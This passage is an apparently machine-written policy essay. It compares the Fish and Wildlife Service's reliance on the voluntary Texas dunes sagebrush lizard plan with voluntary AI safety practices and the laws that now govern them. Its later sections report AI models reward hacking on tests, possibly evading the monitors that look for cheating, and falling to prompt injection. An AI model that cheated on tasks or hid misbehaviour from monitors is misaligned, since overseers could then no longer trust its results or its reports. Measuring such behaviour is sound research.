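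The certainty test also forces officials who are unsure about an effort to either accept or reject it, and the result doesn't reflect their doubts. An effort they think 70 percent likely to succeed may get no weight, while one they think 95 percent likely gets full weight. The policy reduces this problem slightly because officials judge each effort in a plan separately and can accept some and reject others. They can also conclude that a plan makes a species threatened rather than endangered, then write special rules that build on the plan.

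### Betting on the Texas plan

The dunes sagebrush lizard is about 2.5 inches long and lives only among the shinnery oak dunes of southeastern New Mexico and west Texas. Its range overlaps the Permian Basin, the country's largest oil-producing region. Oil companies flatten dunes to build well pads and connect the pads with roads that the lizards avoid crossing. Several studies have found far fewer lizards where there are 13 or more pads per square mile.

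In December 2010 the Service proposed to list the lizard as endangered. Oil companies and ranchers in New Mexico could already join voluntary agreements to protect it, but Texas had nothing similar. The Service said participation would be necessary throughout most of the lizard's habitat. The Texas Comptroller, the state's chief financial officer, then led landowners and industry in writing a plan, completed in 2012.

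Companies that enrolled in the Texas plan agreed to keep out of the lizard's habitat where they could, and otherwise to limit the damage and improve habitat elsewhere. In return, the Service assured them that it would not demand more if it later listed the lizard. The plan limited habitat loss to 1 percent in the first three years, and the Service could raise the limit to as much as 10 percent over 30 years.

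The Service withdrew its proposal in June 2012 after applying the 2003 policy. It estimated that companies had enrolled 71 percent of the lizard's habitat in Texas. In New Mexico, voluntary agreements, federal land rules and a ban on new oil leases covered 95 percent of the habitat. The Service acknowledged that without reliable agreements in both states, it would have expected the threat from oil and gas to continue.

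Defenders of Wildlife and the Center for Biological Diversity sued and lost. In *Defenders of Wildlife v. Jewell* (2016), the D.C. Circuit gave the agency a great deal of freedom in applying the criteria.

The groups argued that the plan failed the fifth criterion because nobody had specified how much participation it needed. The judges agreed that the Service had not explained how the plan identified a specific level. But they noted that the Service had called for participation across most of the habitat, and that 71 percent enrolment was well above half. Texas companies had also paid more than $773,000 in fees, and two large operators that had helped the New Mexico agreements succeed had joined the Texas plan. Enrolment in New Mexico had reached 83 percent, and the judges found it reasonable to expect similar enrolment in Texas. They added that the criteria only guide the Service's analysis,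 and that no single one is necessary or sufficient.

The groups also warned that companies would lose interest once the threat of listing had passed. A company that left would lose only the fees it had paid and the credits it had built up for damaging habitat. The Service replied that the threat remained because it could start listing again if enrolment declined substantially, by emergency rule if necessary, and the judges accepted this.

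Another problem was that Texas law and the plan kept the enrolled properties secret, so the Service would see only totals for each dune complex, which might mix enrolled and unenrolled land. The judges acknowledged that the plan might not be foolproof, but said that not every regulatory regime is. They thought these totals were enough because the plan's administrator would check individual companies, and the Service could revoke the whole permit if the administrator did this badly.

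The judges did not decide whether the Act allows the Service to rely on voluntary agreements at all, because the groups had told the lower court that they were not challenging the policy itself. They also held that the groups had raised some objections too late, including that enrolment was lower in the best habitat. Another was that one party may own the surface of a property while another owns the minerals beneath it, so enrolling one does not bind the other.

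### What the plan delivered

Twelve years of results appear in the U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service's *Endangered Species Status for the Dunes Sagebrush Lizard* (2024), the rule that finally listed the lizard. Enrolment in the Texas plan changed as follows:

| Year | Participants | Acres enrolled | Lizard habitat enrolled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | 29 | 297,004 | 71 percent of Texas habitat |
| 2020 | 8 wished to stay | 70,397 | Not given |
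| End of 2023 | 7 | 334,323 | 50,816 acres |

Enrollment collapsed after the plan changed managers. In 2018 the Comptroller proposed a new agreement to fix the plan's problems, but the Service did not approve it. The Comptroller stopped running the plan, and in 2020 the Service transferred a revised version to the American Conservation Foundation. Most participants did not move to the revised plan. The enrolled area fell by 76 percent. If the habitat in that area fell by the same proportion, the share of Texas habitat enrolled dropped from 71 to about 17 percent.

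By 2023 the enrolled area was larger than in 2012, although there were only a quarter as many participants, and only 15 percent of it was lizard habitat. Some land also counted more than once, because the surface and the minerals can be enrolled separately. New Mexico's figures were even harder to interpret, because participants there had enrolled 5.65 million acres in a programme that also protected the lesser prairie chicken, a ground-nesting bird. The lizard has only about 1.25 million acres of habitat across both states.

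The Service knew less about what participants were doing on the land. It was "unsure" how far they had carried out the required measures in Texas and did not know all the places where they had done so. A second Texas agreement, led mainly by sand-mining companies, began in 2021, but by early 2024 nobody had reported any specific protective action under it. Some measures, such as clearing mesquite, a shrub that invades the dunes, had brought little benefit even when companies used them. For the protection formula, the Service had a shaky estimate of coverage, almost no information about use and growing doubts about efficacy.

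Between 2012 and 2018, activities under the Texas plan harmed 4,564 acres of habitat. That is less than 1 percent of the 520,161 acres of shinnery oak duneland that the Service mapped across both states, so development by participants can explain only a small part of the lizard's decline. The Service found that 35 percent of the duneland was so degraded that it was unlikely to support lizards. It considered the lizard "functionally extinct" across 47 percent of its range.

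Much of that damage was older than the voluntary agreements. It came from a century of drilling and from herbicides that ranchers and land managers used on the oak in the 1980s and 1990s. This helps explain why parts of New Mexico fared badly even though about 85 percent of the lizard's range there was enrolled. In one part of the southern Mescalero Sandhills, only 17 percent of the duneland was still minimally disturbed. The New Mexico agreements also allowed development as close as 30 metres from the dunes, which isolated patches of good habitat from one another.

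Sand mining was a new threat to the lizard. The mines supply sand that drillers pump into wells to hold open cracks in the rock. The first mine in the lizard's range opened in 2017, and by the end of 2018 there were 17, all in Texas. A mine completely removes the dunes and the oak. The 2012 plan covered oil and gas, farming and ranching, so even perfect compliance with it would not have stopped the mines.

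The Service therefore listed the lizard as endangered, effective June 2024. The older agreements had run for more than a decade and the newest for three years, so the Service could judge them all on their record and did not apply the 2003 policy. Some commenters asked it to list the lizard as threatened instead and exempt companies that kept to their agreements. It answered that the lizard was already in danger of extinction, and that the Service could not choose a category for the sake of flexibility.

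### How the listing ended

Texas sued in September 2024. Its *Complaint and Petition for Review* (2024) accused the Service of ignoring voluntary conservation and the Service's own 2003 policy. It also objected to the Service's use of a habitat model instead of a count of lizards. The Service had used the model because nobody had population data for the whole range. The only population estimates were for New Mexico, and the Service thought those were too high.

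The Trump administration stopped defending the rule in 2026. According to the Miami Herald's *U.S. revokes endangered species listing for Permian Basin lizard*, the Service now believed it had made a "serious and fundamental" error by assuming that nobody could restore the lizard's habitat and by discounting promising experiments. In July 2026 Judge David Counts approved a settlement that cancelled the listing, ruling that the Service "failed to properly consider habitat restoration" (Fox 7 Austin, *West Texas lizard loses endangered-species protections after court ruling*, 2026).

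Legal Newsline's *Paxton settlement ends endangered lizard protection* reports that the Service acknowledged in the settlement that its information on conservation work in the two states was incomplete and potentially inaccurate. The settlement therefore does not establish that the voluntary plans were working. The Service has 24 months to issue a new finding, and until then the lizard has no federal listing unless a court restores it.

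The Center for Biological Diversity had tried to join the case in 2025 to defend the listing, but the court refused because the government would defend it. The group appealed on August 14, 2026, according to its *Appeal Aims to Keep Dunes Sagebrush Lizards Protected in Texas, New Mexico* (2026). Its earlier appeal of the court's refusal to let it join was also pending in the Fifth Circuit.

### When the Service distrusted a voluntary plan

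The Service has also lost in court for giving a voluntary plan too little weight. It had listed the lesser prairie chicken as threatened despite a conservation plan by the Western Association of Fish and Wildlife Agencies. The Permian Basin Petroleum Association and four New Mexico counties sued. In September 2015 a federal court in Texas ruled that the Service had not properly evaluated the plan under the 2003 policy, and cancelled the listing.

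The Service asked the court to leave the listing in place while the agency redid its analysis. According to Endangered Species Law and Policy, a blog by the law firm Nossaman, the court refused on February 29, 2016, finding the Service's evidence speculative and its original analysis invalid. The next day, the D.C. Circuit upheld the Service's reliance on the Texas lizard plan.

The two results are compatible because neither court had to decide whether a plan would save the species. Judges review whether the agency followed its own policy and gave adequate reasons, so an agency that explains itself well can win whether it trusts a plan or rejects it. If a court finds that the Service trusted a plan too readily, the Service has to reconsider listing the species. But if a court finds that the Service was too sceptical and cancels the listing, the species loses protection, perhaps for years,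 even if a better analysis would have supported the listing.

The Service listed the prairie chicken again in 2022 and lost that listing too, for a different reason. According to ELR's *Texas v. United States Department of the Interior* (2025), the Service told the court that it had not properly justified treating the bird's northern and southern populations separately, and Judge Counts cancelled the listing at the Service's request in August 2025.

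### Where the certainty test fell short

The demand for certainty had some effect in the lizard's case. In 2010 the Service refused to rely on a federal land plan that had many exceptions and no scheduled monitoring, or on agreements that covered only New Mexico. Texas responded with a plan that had fees, reporting and a limit on habitat loss. Without the prospect of a listing, the state would have had much less reason to write the plan.

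But the Service tested the Texas plan only once, when enrolment was high. The plan's weakness turned out to be that companies could abandon their commitments at little cost. The policy mentions the length of landowners' commitments in its fencing example but not in its list of criteria. A 20 percent discount like EPA's would not have changed the decision, because it would have lowered enrolment from 71 percent to 57 percent, which is still most of the habitat.

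A required minimum for enrolment would have been more useful. If the Service had committed in 2012 to propose listing whenever enrolment fell below half of Texas habitat, the drop in 2020 would probably have triggered a proposal. Instead it had promised to consider listing if enrolment "declined substantially", which left the timing to its own judgement. The D.C. Circuit had accepted the plan without a stated level of participation, so there was no clear point at which the plan would have failed. The Center for Biological Diversity petitioned for a listing in 2018 and sued in 2022, and the Service proposed one in July 2023.

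In 2024 the Service attributed the Texas plan's poor performance partly to split ownership and the activities of non-participants. Both had been raised in objections that the judges set aside as too late. Because of secrecy, the Service also still could not tell where conservation was happening. An independent inspector could have visited a random sample of enrolled sites and reported how many had the promised measures without revealing their locations.

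How much certainty the Service should demand depends partly on whether people can restore the dunes. The 2024 rule described dune loss as effectively permanent, because dunes take centuries or longer to rebuild naturally and nobody had managed to recreate the habitat at a large scale. If that is right, relisting the species after a voluntary plan fails can prevent further damage but cannot make up for the damage already done. If restoration works, as the Service now thinks it might, a failed plan does less lasting harm, and the Service can reasonably accept less certainty that a plan will succeed. Its new finding, due by about July 2028, will have to address whether restoration works.

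## What is known about the adoption of voluntary AI safety practices

Researchers who study the safety practices of AI companies can read what the companies publish, but they seldom see what the staff do. The Fish and Wildlife Service had a similar problem with the Texas lizard plan, since it knew how much land companies had enrolled but not what they were doing there.

Six practices come up most often in companies' pledges and in studies of them. Several concern a model's weights, the numbers it learns in training. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model and remove its safeguards.

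| Practice | What a company does | Danger it addresses | Who has to take part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Publishes a policy that names dangerous abilities and what it will do if a model has them | A company builds or releases a dangerous model without safeguards | Every company able to build such a model |
| Testing before release | Checks a new model for those abilities | The danger comes to light only after the public has the model | Every company able to build such a model |
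| Outside evaluation | Lets independent experts test the model or review its own tests | The company misses a problem or plays it down | Every company able to build such a model |
| Weight security | Limits access, defends its computers and watches for insider theft | A thief runs the model without safeguards | Every company that holds a dangerous model's weights |
| Marking of AI-generated content | Adds a label or hidden signal to images, audio and video | People mistake fakes for real recordings | Nearly all makers of generators, and the platforms that show the content |
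| Incident sharing | Tells other companies and governments about accidents and misuse | The same failure happens again elsewhere | At least two companies, and more is better |

A single careless company can cause most of these dangers, for example by releasing a model that helps terrorists make a biological weapon or by losing its weights to a thief. As with the virus laboratories, a regulator most needs to know which capable companies have not adopted the relevant practices. The benefit of incident sharing grows more gradually, because each company that joins adds lessons from its own accidents. The benefit of marking depends more on near-universal adoption, because until nearly every generator marks its images, an unmarked image could be a photograph or a fake.

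### Scoring what companies disclose

In 2023 the White House obtained eight voluntary commitments from 15 AI companies, and Apple joined in 2024. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, split the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and scored all 16 companies on what each had disclosed by the end of 2024. Two researchers scored every indicator separately and agreed on 76 percent of the scores, and the team then settled the rest. A company scored zero on an indicator if the researchers found no adequate public evidence.

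Wang and colleagues found an average score of 52 percent. Scores ranged from 83 percent for OpenAI to 13 percent for Apple, and the six highest-scoring companies were the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry safety body. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they had tested for every type of risk the commitment listed.

A regulator could truthfully report adoption of information sharing, the closest measure of incident sharing, as 100 percent or 12.5 percent, depending on what it counts. All 16 companies belonged to some forum for sharing information. Nine shared information with other companies, seven belonged to a forum that demonstrably shared information about risks, and only two had an arrangement to share non-public information with the government.

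Weight security had the lowest average score, 17 percent, and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero. But companies have good reason not to describe how they guard their weights, and these companies had never promised to publish evidence of this. If a zero means only that a company published no evidence, the share with at least one of the three security practices the researchers looked for could be anywhere from 31 to 100 percent. Some of the 11 also develop few models of their own, so they may have little to guard. Still, for each practice, at least one company gave public evidence, which suggests that others could disclose more without helping thieves.

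Weight security looks almost universal when judged by companies' written policies. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found security measures for weights in 11 of the 12 safety frameworks that companies had published. Wang and colleagues instead required evidence of particular practices, such as a programme to detect insider threats. Neither count measures whether the security would stop a thief.

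The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) covers more recent conduct but fewer companies. The institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risks, gathered evidence on nine companies up to June 3, 2026, using 37 indicators. Seven outside experts graded the companies in six areas. Anthropic ranked first with a C+, or 2.66 on a scale where an A+ equals 4.3, and Mistral came last with 0.33.

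The institute also sent the companies a survey, and the four that did not reply (Alibaba Cloud, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral) received the four lowest scores. These companies may be less careful, but the reviewers also had less evidence about them, and replying to the survey was one of the indicators used in scoring. The institute acknowledges that it cannot easily tell poor transparency from poor practice, and that it has to assume companies' official reports are truthful. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* reports that several of the reviewers share the institute's concerns about advanced AI.

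The grades cannot replace adoption figures. Reviewers judged how good each company's practices were and chose their own weights for the indicators, so a regulator could not use a grade such as C+ in the protection formula.

The evidence behind the grades is more useful than the grades themselves. Reviewers found documented processes for testing models for dangerous abilities at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, less thorough testing at Meta, and large gaps at xAI. They found little or nothing to assess at the other four companies. Almost no company had obtained an independent review of its safety tests. Developers paid some of the outsiders who tested their models, and several companies disclosed little about whether testers were free to publish. The institute could not assess how well companies protect their model weights, because companies rarely disclose what they do.

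### Counting safety frameworks

Safety frameworks are the easiest practice to count because companies publish them. At a 2024 summit in Seoul, 16 companies promised to publish one, and four more joined later. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists 12 of these 20 companies (60 percent) as having done so and six as having published nothing. The other two, IBM and Samsung, have published related documents that METR does not count as full frameworks.

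In 2026, the Future of Life Institute found safety frameworks at five of the nine companies on its list. Two of the nine, DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud, are not among the 20 companies on METR's list. Adding them to METR's list gives 12 companies with frameworks out of 22, or 55 percent. No list covers every company that could build a dangerous model.

These counts do not distinguish vague frameworks from detailed ones. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) scored the same 12 frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18 percent, with scores ranging from 8 percent for Cohere to 34 percent for Anthropic. A company that matched its best peer on every criterion would score 54 percent. Many frameworks say that the company "may consider" a serious step such as pausing development, so outsiders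 cannot tell whether it has broken its word.

Stelling and colleagues also warn that a documented commitment may not reflect what a company does. Brittney Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* gives examples from the Midas Project, which tracks AI companies' safety policies. In August 2025 xAI published a framework, which makes it an adopter in a count of frameworks. The framework barred xAI from deploying a model that lied more than half the time on a particular honesty test. A week later the company released a coding model that lied 71.9 percent of the time on that test. It argued that the limit did not apply to a model designed for coding.

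Counting frameworks can also miss changes in what they say. METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions of Anthropic's framework since 2023. METR's count of December 2025 found conditions for halting development in eight companies' frameworks, including Anthropic's. According to Gallagher, Anthropic's February 2026 version dropped the company's central commitment to pause development if it could not meet its safety thresholds. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers concluded in 2026 that four of the eight companies had weakened or abandoned their pledges to pause unilaterally.

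### Marking AI-generated images

Companies mark AI-generated images by printing a visible label on the picture, attaching information to the file, or adding an invisible watermark, a pattern in the pixels that software can detect. Many follow a standard for signed file information from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) notes that C2PA information is optional and that screenshots and most uploads remove it. A viewer therefore learns nothing from its absence. *From Forensics to Ecosystems* (2026) explains that platforms could deter people from removing the information only by treating its absence as suspicious. This would require nearly all content, including genuine photographs, to carry it.

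Rijsbosch, van Dijck and Kollnig (2025), in *Adoption of Watermarking Measures for AI-Generated content*, tested 50 widely used image generators rather than relying on what companies say. They found most of the generators through the top results in Google Search and Apple's App Store. They asked each for at least two pictures, including a deepfake, then looked for machine-readable marks in the image files, documentation and any public code.

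| Type of generator | Tested | Marked at least some images |
|---|---|---|
| Company uses its own model | 10 | 8 |
| App uses another company's model through a paid or public connection | 15 | 6 |
| Open model on the sharing site Hugging Face | 10 | 2 |
| App uses another company's model under its own brand | 15 | 3 |
| Total | 50 | 19 (38%) |

Only nine generators added a visible label, and five of those let users avoid it, in some cases by paying. The researchers may have missed some invisible watermarks because they had detectors for only two kinds.

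The 38 percent figure measures adoption among generators, counting a little-known app as much as ChatGPT. It doesn't measure coverage, the share of all AI images that carry a mark, which could be much higher. The share of dangerous fakes with a mark could be lower, because someone who wants to deceive people can choose a generator that doesn't add one.

Some large companies have since done more. *Seeing Is No Longer Believing* (2026) reports that OpenAI now combines C2PA information with an invisible watermark, and that Google embeds a watermark in the output of its newer image models. However, *AI Watermarking* (2026) describes the marking of content from commercial models as "limited but growing", and most common for images.

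A mark helps ordinary viewers only if a platform detects it and shows a label. Indicator, a publication that investigates online deception, tested whether platforms do this by posting AI-generated images and videos on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube. Indicator's *Tech platforms fail to label AI content* reports that the platforms correctly labelled 169 of 516 posts in 2025. When Indicator repeated the test in early 2026 with more than 200 items, LinkedIn and Pinterest did best, at 67 percent. Instagram labelled 15 of 105 images, according to *AI labeling is still very much a work in progress*.

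Indicator also found that Meta did not seem to be adding C2PA information to images from its meta.ai service, although Meta sits on the C2PA steering committee. Wang and colleagues had given Meta the full score for its marking commitment, based on what the company had published by the end of 2024. Meta may mark images in other ways, but readers could not tell from its public statements what a user's file would contain.

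Losses at each step compound. Suppose 80 percent of fakes come from generators that add marks, 80 percent of those marks survive uploading, and platforms label half of the images whose marks survive. Only 32 percent of fakes would carry a label, even though each company could point to a practice it had adopted.

Marking AI-generated content is no longer voluntary everywhere. California's rules took effect on August 2, 2026 for generators with more than a million monthly users, according to Morgan Lewis' *New California AI Disclosure Rules Become Operative* (2026). Indicator and the human rights group WITNESS then looked for the public detection tools that the law requires. They found none at seven of 13 companies, according to Indicator's *AI generators are now required to offer detection tools*. Only one of the detectors they found recognised every image from its own company's generator.

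### Who is missing from the counts

Most studies cover companies that signed a pledge or rank among the leaders in AI, so the counts of frameworks leave out small developers that fit neither description. The study of image generators is an exception, and it suggests that large companies are not representative of the rest. Eight of the ten generators from companies that used their own models marked their images, compared with 11 of the other 40.

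Nobody has measured how many people who modify open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights, adopt safety practices. Mistral objected to its low grade, telling Axios that the businesses that use its models decide how to adapt them and can build in the controls they need. That may be true, but there is no evidence of how many do. The image study shows that a protection can easily disappear when someone else builds on a model. Stability AI and Black Forest Labs provide software that adds invisible watermarks, but many apps that used their models produced images with no detectable mark.

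Companies also use new models internally before releasing them, so a company can test every model before release and still have staff using an untested one for some time. The Future of Life Institute found that only OpenAI disclosed how outside testing related to internal use. OpenAI indicated that testers had finished only after a period of broad internal use. A count of tests before release therefore overstates the protection against dangers that can begin inside a company, such as a model acting against instructions or an employee misusing it.

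Organisations that buy AI systems get less attention than developers. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) found that more organisations were adopting policies on responsible AI use, but that progress was uneven and slower than the spread of AI.

### Testing the models instead

Evaluators can test AI models directly instead of counting how many developers use each safety practice. They give each model the same tasks and record how often it misbehaves, whatever practices its developer follows.

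The security company Gray Swan (2026) launched a public tracker of such tests on December 1, 2026. One test measures reward hacking, in which an AI agent exploits a loophole to get a good score without doing the task. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* gives the rates across 25 scenarios:

| Model | Developer | Rate of cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
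| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

Even the lowest rate of cheating can matter. TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* quotes Gray Swan's advice that developers should aim for a rate near zero, because agents have opportunities to cheat many times a day. An agent with a 0.8 percent chance of cheating at each of 100 independent opportunities would have a 55 percent chance of cheating at least once.

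Gray Swan also tested prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that a model reads. Attackers succeeded within 15 attempts 2.3 percent of the time against Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 94.3 percent of the time against an open-weight model from Nvidia. Google's models were among both the best and the worst in the tracker, depending on the model and the danger, so a single score for a company's practices would hide these differences.

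Test results depend on the tasks as well as the models. The nonprofit Center for AI Safety runs its own test, CheatBench. IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’* reports that Claude Opus 5.5 had the lowest cheating rate, at 11 percent, and the runner-up had a rate of 39 percent. OpenAI models took the first four places in Gray Swan's test, but any that CheatBench covered must have cheated at least 39 percent of the time on that test. The two groups may have tested different versions of the models. Even so, a regulator should not treat either figure as the rate at which a model cheats in ordinary work.

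Evaluators can also miss cheating. The UK government's AI Security Institute uses another AI model to look for it in records of the tested model's actions. The institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* calls the results lower bounds because this monitor may miss some instances. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* reports that all five models in the institute's cybersecurity tests took forbidden shortcuts. Mantas Mazeika, who helped develop CheatBench, told IT Brew that training can inadvertently teach models to evade monitors. If so, a low measured rate could mean that a model cheats rarely or that it hides cheating well.

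The tracker's independence is also a concern because Gray Swan does private evaluations for AI companies and developed 12 of the 17 tests with Nvidia, whose models it also tests. Gray Swan says it pays for the public evaluations itself and controls the findings, and it publishes the results so others can check them.

Testing works best for models that outsiders can use. It cannot show how a company treats an unreleased model or how well it guards model weights, so a regulator would need another way to learn about those practices.

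### Whether the practices reduce harm

There is little evidence that any of the six practices has reduced harm. According to Gallagher, the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, by Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, found that 12 companies had published or updated safety frameworks in 2025 but that the frameworks' effectiveness remained uncertain. The worst events the frameworks are meant to prevent, such as a biological attack that AI made possible, are rare or have never happened, so researchers cannot compare how often they occur with and without a framework.

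Comparing companies does not settle the question. Anthropic and OpenAI have the highest scores in the Future of Life Institute's index and low rates of cheating in Gray Swan's test, while xAI does badly on both. But Google DeepMind ranks third in the index, and its Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated more often than xAI's Grok 4.7. With so few companies, any pattern could be due to chance. Companies with more money and staff may also publish more and train better-behaved models, and the same problem arises with the factories that joined voluntary pollution programmes.

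A strict framework might weaken the testing it depends on. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's original framework, said it had created "an enormous amount of pressure" to declare that the company's models lacked dangerous abilities, because finding them could have forced a slowdown. Karnofsky did not think the company had made unreasonable judgements as a result. Even so, a regulator that gives credit for a framework should ask who checks the test results.

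The evidence on marking AI content is limited to how much of it platforms label. Indicator's second audit found that every platform except Instagram labelled a larger share of AI content than in the first. Indicator did not measure whether the labels led fewer people to believe fakes, and it noted that ordinary users struggle to interpret the labels.

Evaluators can measure the effect of some safeguards directly by running the same attacks on a model with the safeguard on and then off. This avoids comparing careful companies with careless ones, but the result applies only to the attacks they tried. Gray Swan found that safeguards against chemical and biological misuse weaken under sustained attack, so a test that stopped after a few attempts would overstate their effectiveness.

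Testing a model cannot show whether its developer guards the weights or follows its own safety framework, but a regulator could send inspectors to check. The 22 companies on the METR and Future of Life Institute lists are few enough to visit individually. Inspectors could report how many met a security standard without describing any company's defences. They would also have to look for capable developers on neither list.

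## How AI laws treat voluntary safety practices

Governments have so far relied mostly on what leading AI companies write down or volunteer, rather than sending inspectors to all of them. The European Union requires companies with the most advanced models to manage serious risks, and lets them show this by following a voluntary code. California and New York require large companies to publish their safety frameworks and follow them. The US federal government invites companies to submit models for testing but does not require it.

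### The EU's code of practice

Since 2 August 2025, the EU's AI Act has placed duties on companies that provide general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks. Companies with the most advanced models must also evaluate them, reduce serious risks and protect the models against theft. A company can show that it meets these duties by following the voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice.

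The European Commission's *AI Office invites providers to sign the GPAI Code of Practice* (2025) describes what providers gain by signing. Signatories get simpler compliance, and the Commission focuses its enforcement on whether they keep to the code. A company that doesn't sign has to prove compliance some other way, which the Commission expects to mean more paperwork and less legal certainty.

Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025) lists Amazon, Google, Microsoft, IBM, OpenAI and Mistral among the first signatories. Meta refused to sign, arguing that Europe was "heading down the wrong path on AI", but it still has to obey the AI Act. The number of signatures is weak evidence of how many companies use the practices. Securing model weights and testing for dangerous abilities are in the code's safety chapter, which applies only to the few companies with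 the most advanced models, so most of the 26 signed up to little more than rules on transparency and copyright.

The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026), it can demand documents, obtain access to models, order a company to reduce a risk, and fine it up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The EU has postponed the Act's rules on high-risk AI systems to December 2027 (European Commission, *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*), but not the duties on general-purpose models. However, companies have until August 2027 to make models that were on the market before August 2025 comply (*European Commission Publishes GPAI Code of Practice* (2025)).

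The EU therefore requires the result by law and gives companies credit for following the code. The Act is a firmer backstop than EPA's because the duty falls on the company that creates the risk, not on a state that has made a promise on its behalf. The credit is still only as reliable as the Commission's checks on whether signatories do what the code describes.

### California and New York

In SB 53, California's 2025 law on advanced AI, legislators found that the major developers had already voluntarily made safety frameworks an industry best practice, but that not all of them reported enough (text in AGORA, *California SB 53*, 2025). The legislators therefore made the reporting compulsory.

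The law's main duties apply to companies that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations and whose group earns over $500 million a year.

| Practice | What SB 53 requires | What the company still decides |
|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Publish one and follow it; publish any major change, with reasons, within 30 days | Which dangers trigger which safeguards |
| Testing before release | Publish a summary of risk assessments and their results by the time the model comes out | How thoroughly to test, and whether to delay a release |
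| Outside evaluation | Describe its approach, and disclose how far outsiders took part | Whether to use outsiders at all |
| Weight security | Describe how it protects unreleased weights, and do what it describes | How strong the protection is |
| Incident sharing | Report critical incidents to the state within 15 days, or to the authorities within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Whether to tell other companies |

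SB 53 requires disclosure and makes a company's published promises legally binding, but it does not dictate what those promises contain. The legislators acknowledged this, writing that "collective safety will depend in part on frontier developers taking due care".

The law will not produce a count of model weight thefts, because a theft is a "critical safety incident" only if it results in death or bodily injury. Companies may not have to report other thefts. The state will publish annual incident figures from 2027, but only anonymised and aggregated ones. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, and only the attorney general can sue.

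New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* has nearly the same duties and almost the same finding about voluntary frameworks. It takes effect on 1 January 2027. Companies will have 72 hours to report a critical incident, and a repeat violation can cost $3 million.

The RAISE Act also requires a list of everyone who ought to use the practice, which most voluntary schemes in other fields lack. Each large developer must register with the state, and Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428* (2026) shows that officials must publish the names. Registration opened in November, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026). The list will leave out developers below the revenue or computing thresholds, but a regulator could use it to calculate what share of the listed developers have adopted a practice.

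California has also begun to give credit for voluntary audits. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* (2026) describes two laws that Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September. AI companies don't need an audit to do business in the state, but having one can help reduce their liability if their AI causes harm. The credit therefore depends on an outside check instead of a company's promise. But the audits assess whether a company has the controls it needs to comply with state law, and SB 53 requires only that a company follow its own framework. A company with a weak framework could pass by following it, much as Responsible Care's auditors certified management systems without assessing how ambitious the goals were.

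Newsom may go further. His order of 18 September gave experts two months to recommend changes to the law, according to Random Lengths News' *Newsom Orders AI Oversight, Advances AI "Kill Switch"* (2026). The options include placing independent verifiers inside the companies, requiring an emergency shutoff for advanced models, and making a loss of control a reportable incident, with this year's attack on the model-sharing site Hugging Face as the example.

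### Federal reliance on voluntary testing

The federal government comes close to treating voluntary testing as sufficient, since it asks developers for nothing else before release. An executive order of June 2026 told agencies to design a scheme in which developers may give the government up to 30 days' early access to a model with advanced hacking abilities, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026). Latham & Watkins (2026), another law firm, stresses that the order creates no licensing or pre-clearance requirement.

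In August, US officials finished a voluntary scheme for testing AI models' hacking abilities (Stanciuc, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*, 2026), but they had not published it by September (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, 2026). The test that decides which models the scheme covers is classified, so outsiders cannot tell how many models should go through it, let alone how many have.

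The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, has most of the testing experience. In May 2026 it announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, adding to its existing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic. It had completed more than 40 evaluations, often on models whose safeguards the developer had reduced or removed, which shows what a thief could do with the weights. That total includes tests from both before and after release, so it gives no adoption rate. The center has no permanent legal standing, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* reports that the earlier agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic did not provide for public transparency.

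Gallagher reports that in March 2026 the White House asked Congress to override state AI laws but did not propose federal requirements for frameworks or outside checks. If Congress agreed, companies would no longer have state disclosure duties, and the voluntary tests would be most of what remained.

### How firm the promises proved

SB 53 binds a company to its framework but lets the company choose which document serves as that framework. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy had the most detailed promises in the industry. Just before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a separate and much less detailed Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy the law. Gallagher points out that the new document defines levels of risk without tying any binding safeguard to them.

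In February 2026, Anthropic changed the policy that the law did not cover, dropping its unilateral commitment to pause development. Its chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, told *TIME* that the company couldn't make unilateral commitments while competitors were "blazing ahead". Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht had predicted in 2024 that companies would discard such policies once they became inconvenient. Even if Anthropic had filed the stronger policy under SB 53, it could have made the same change as long as it published its reasons within 30 days.

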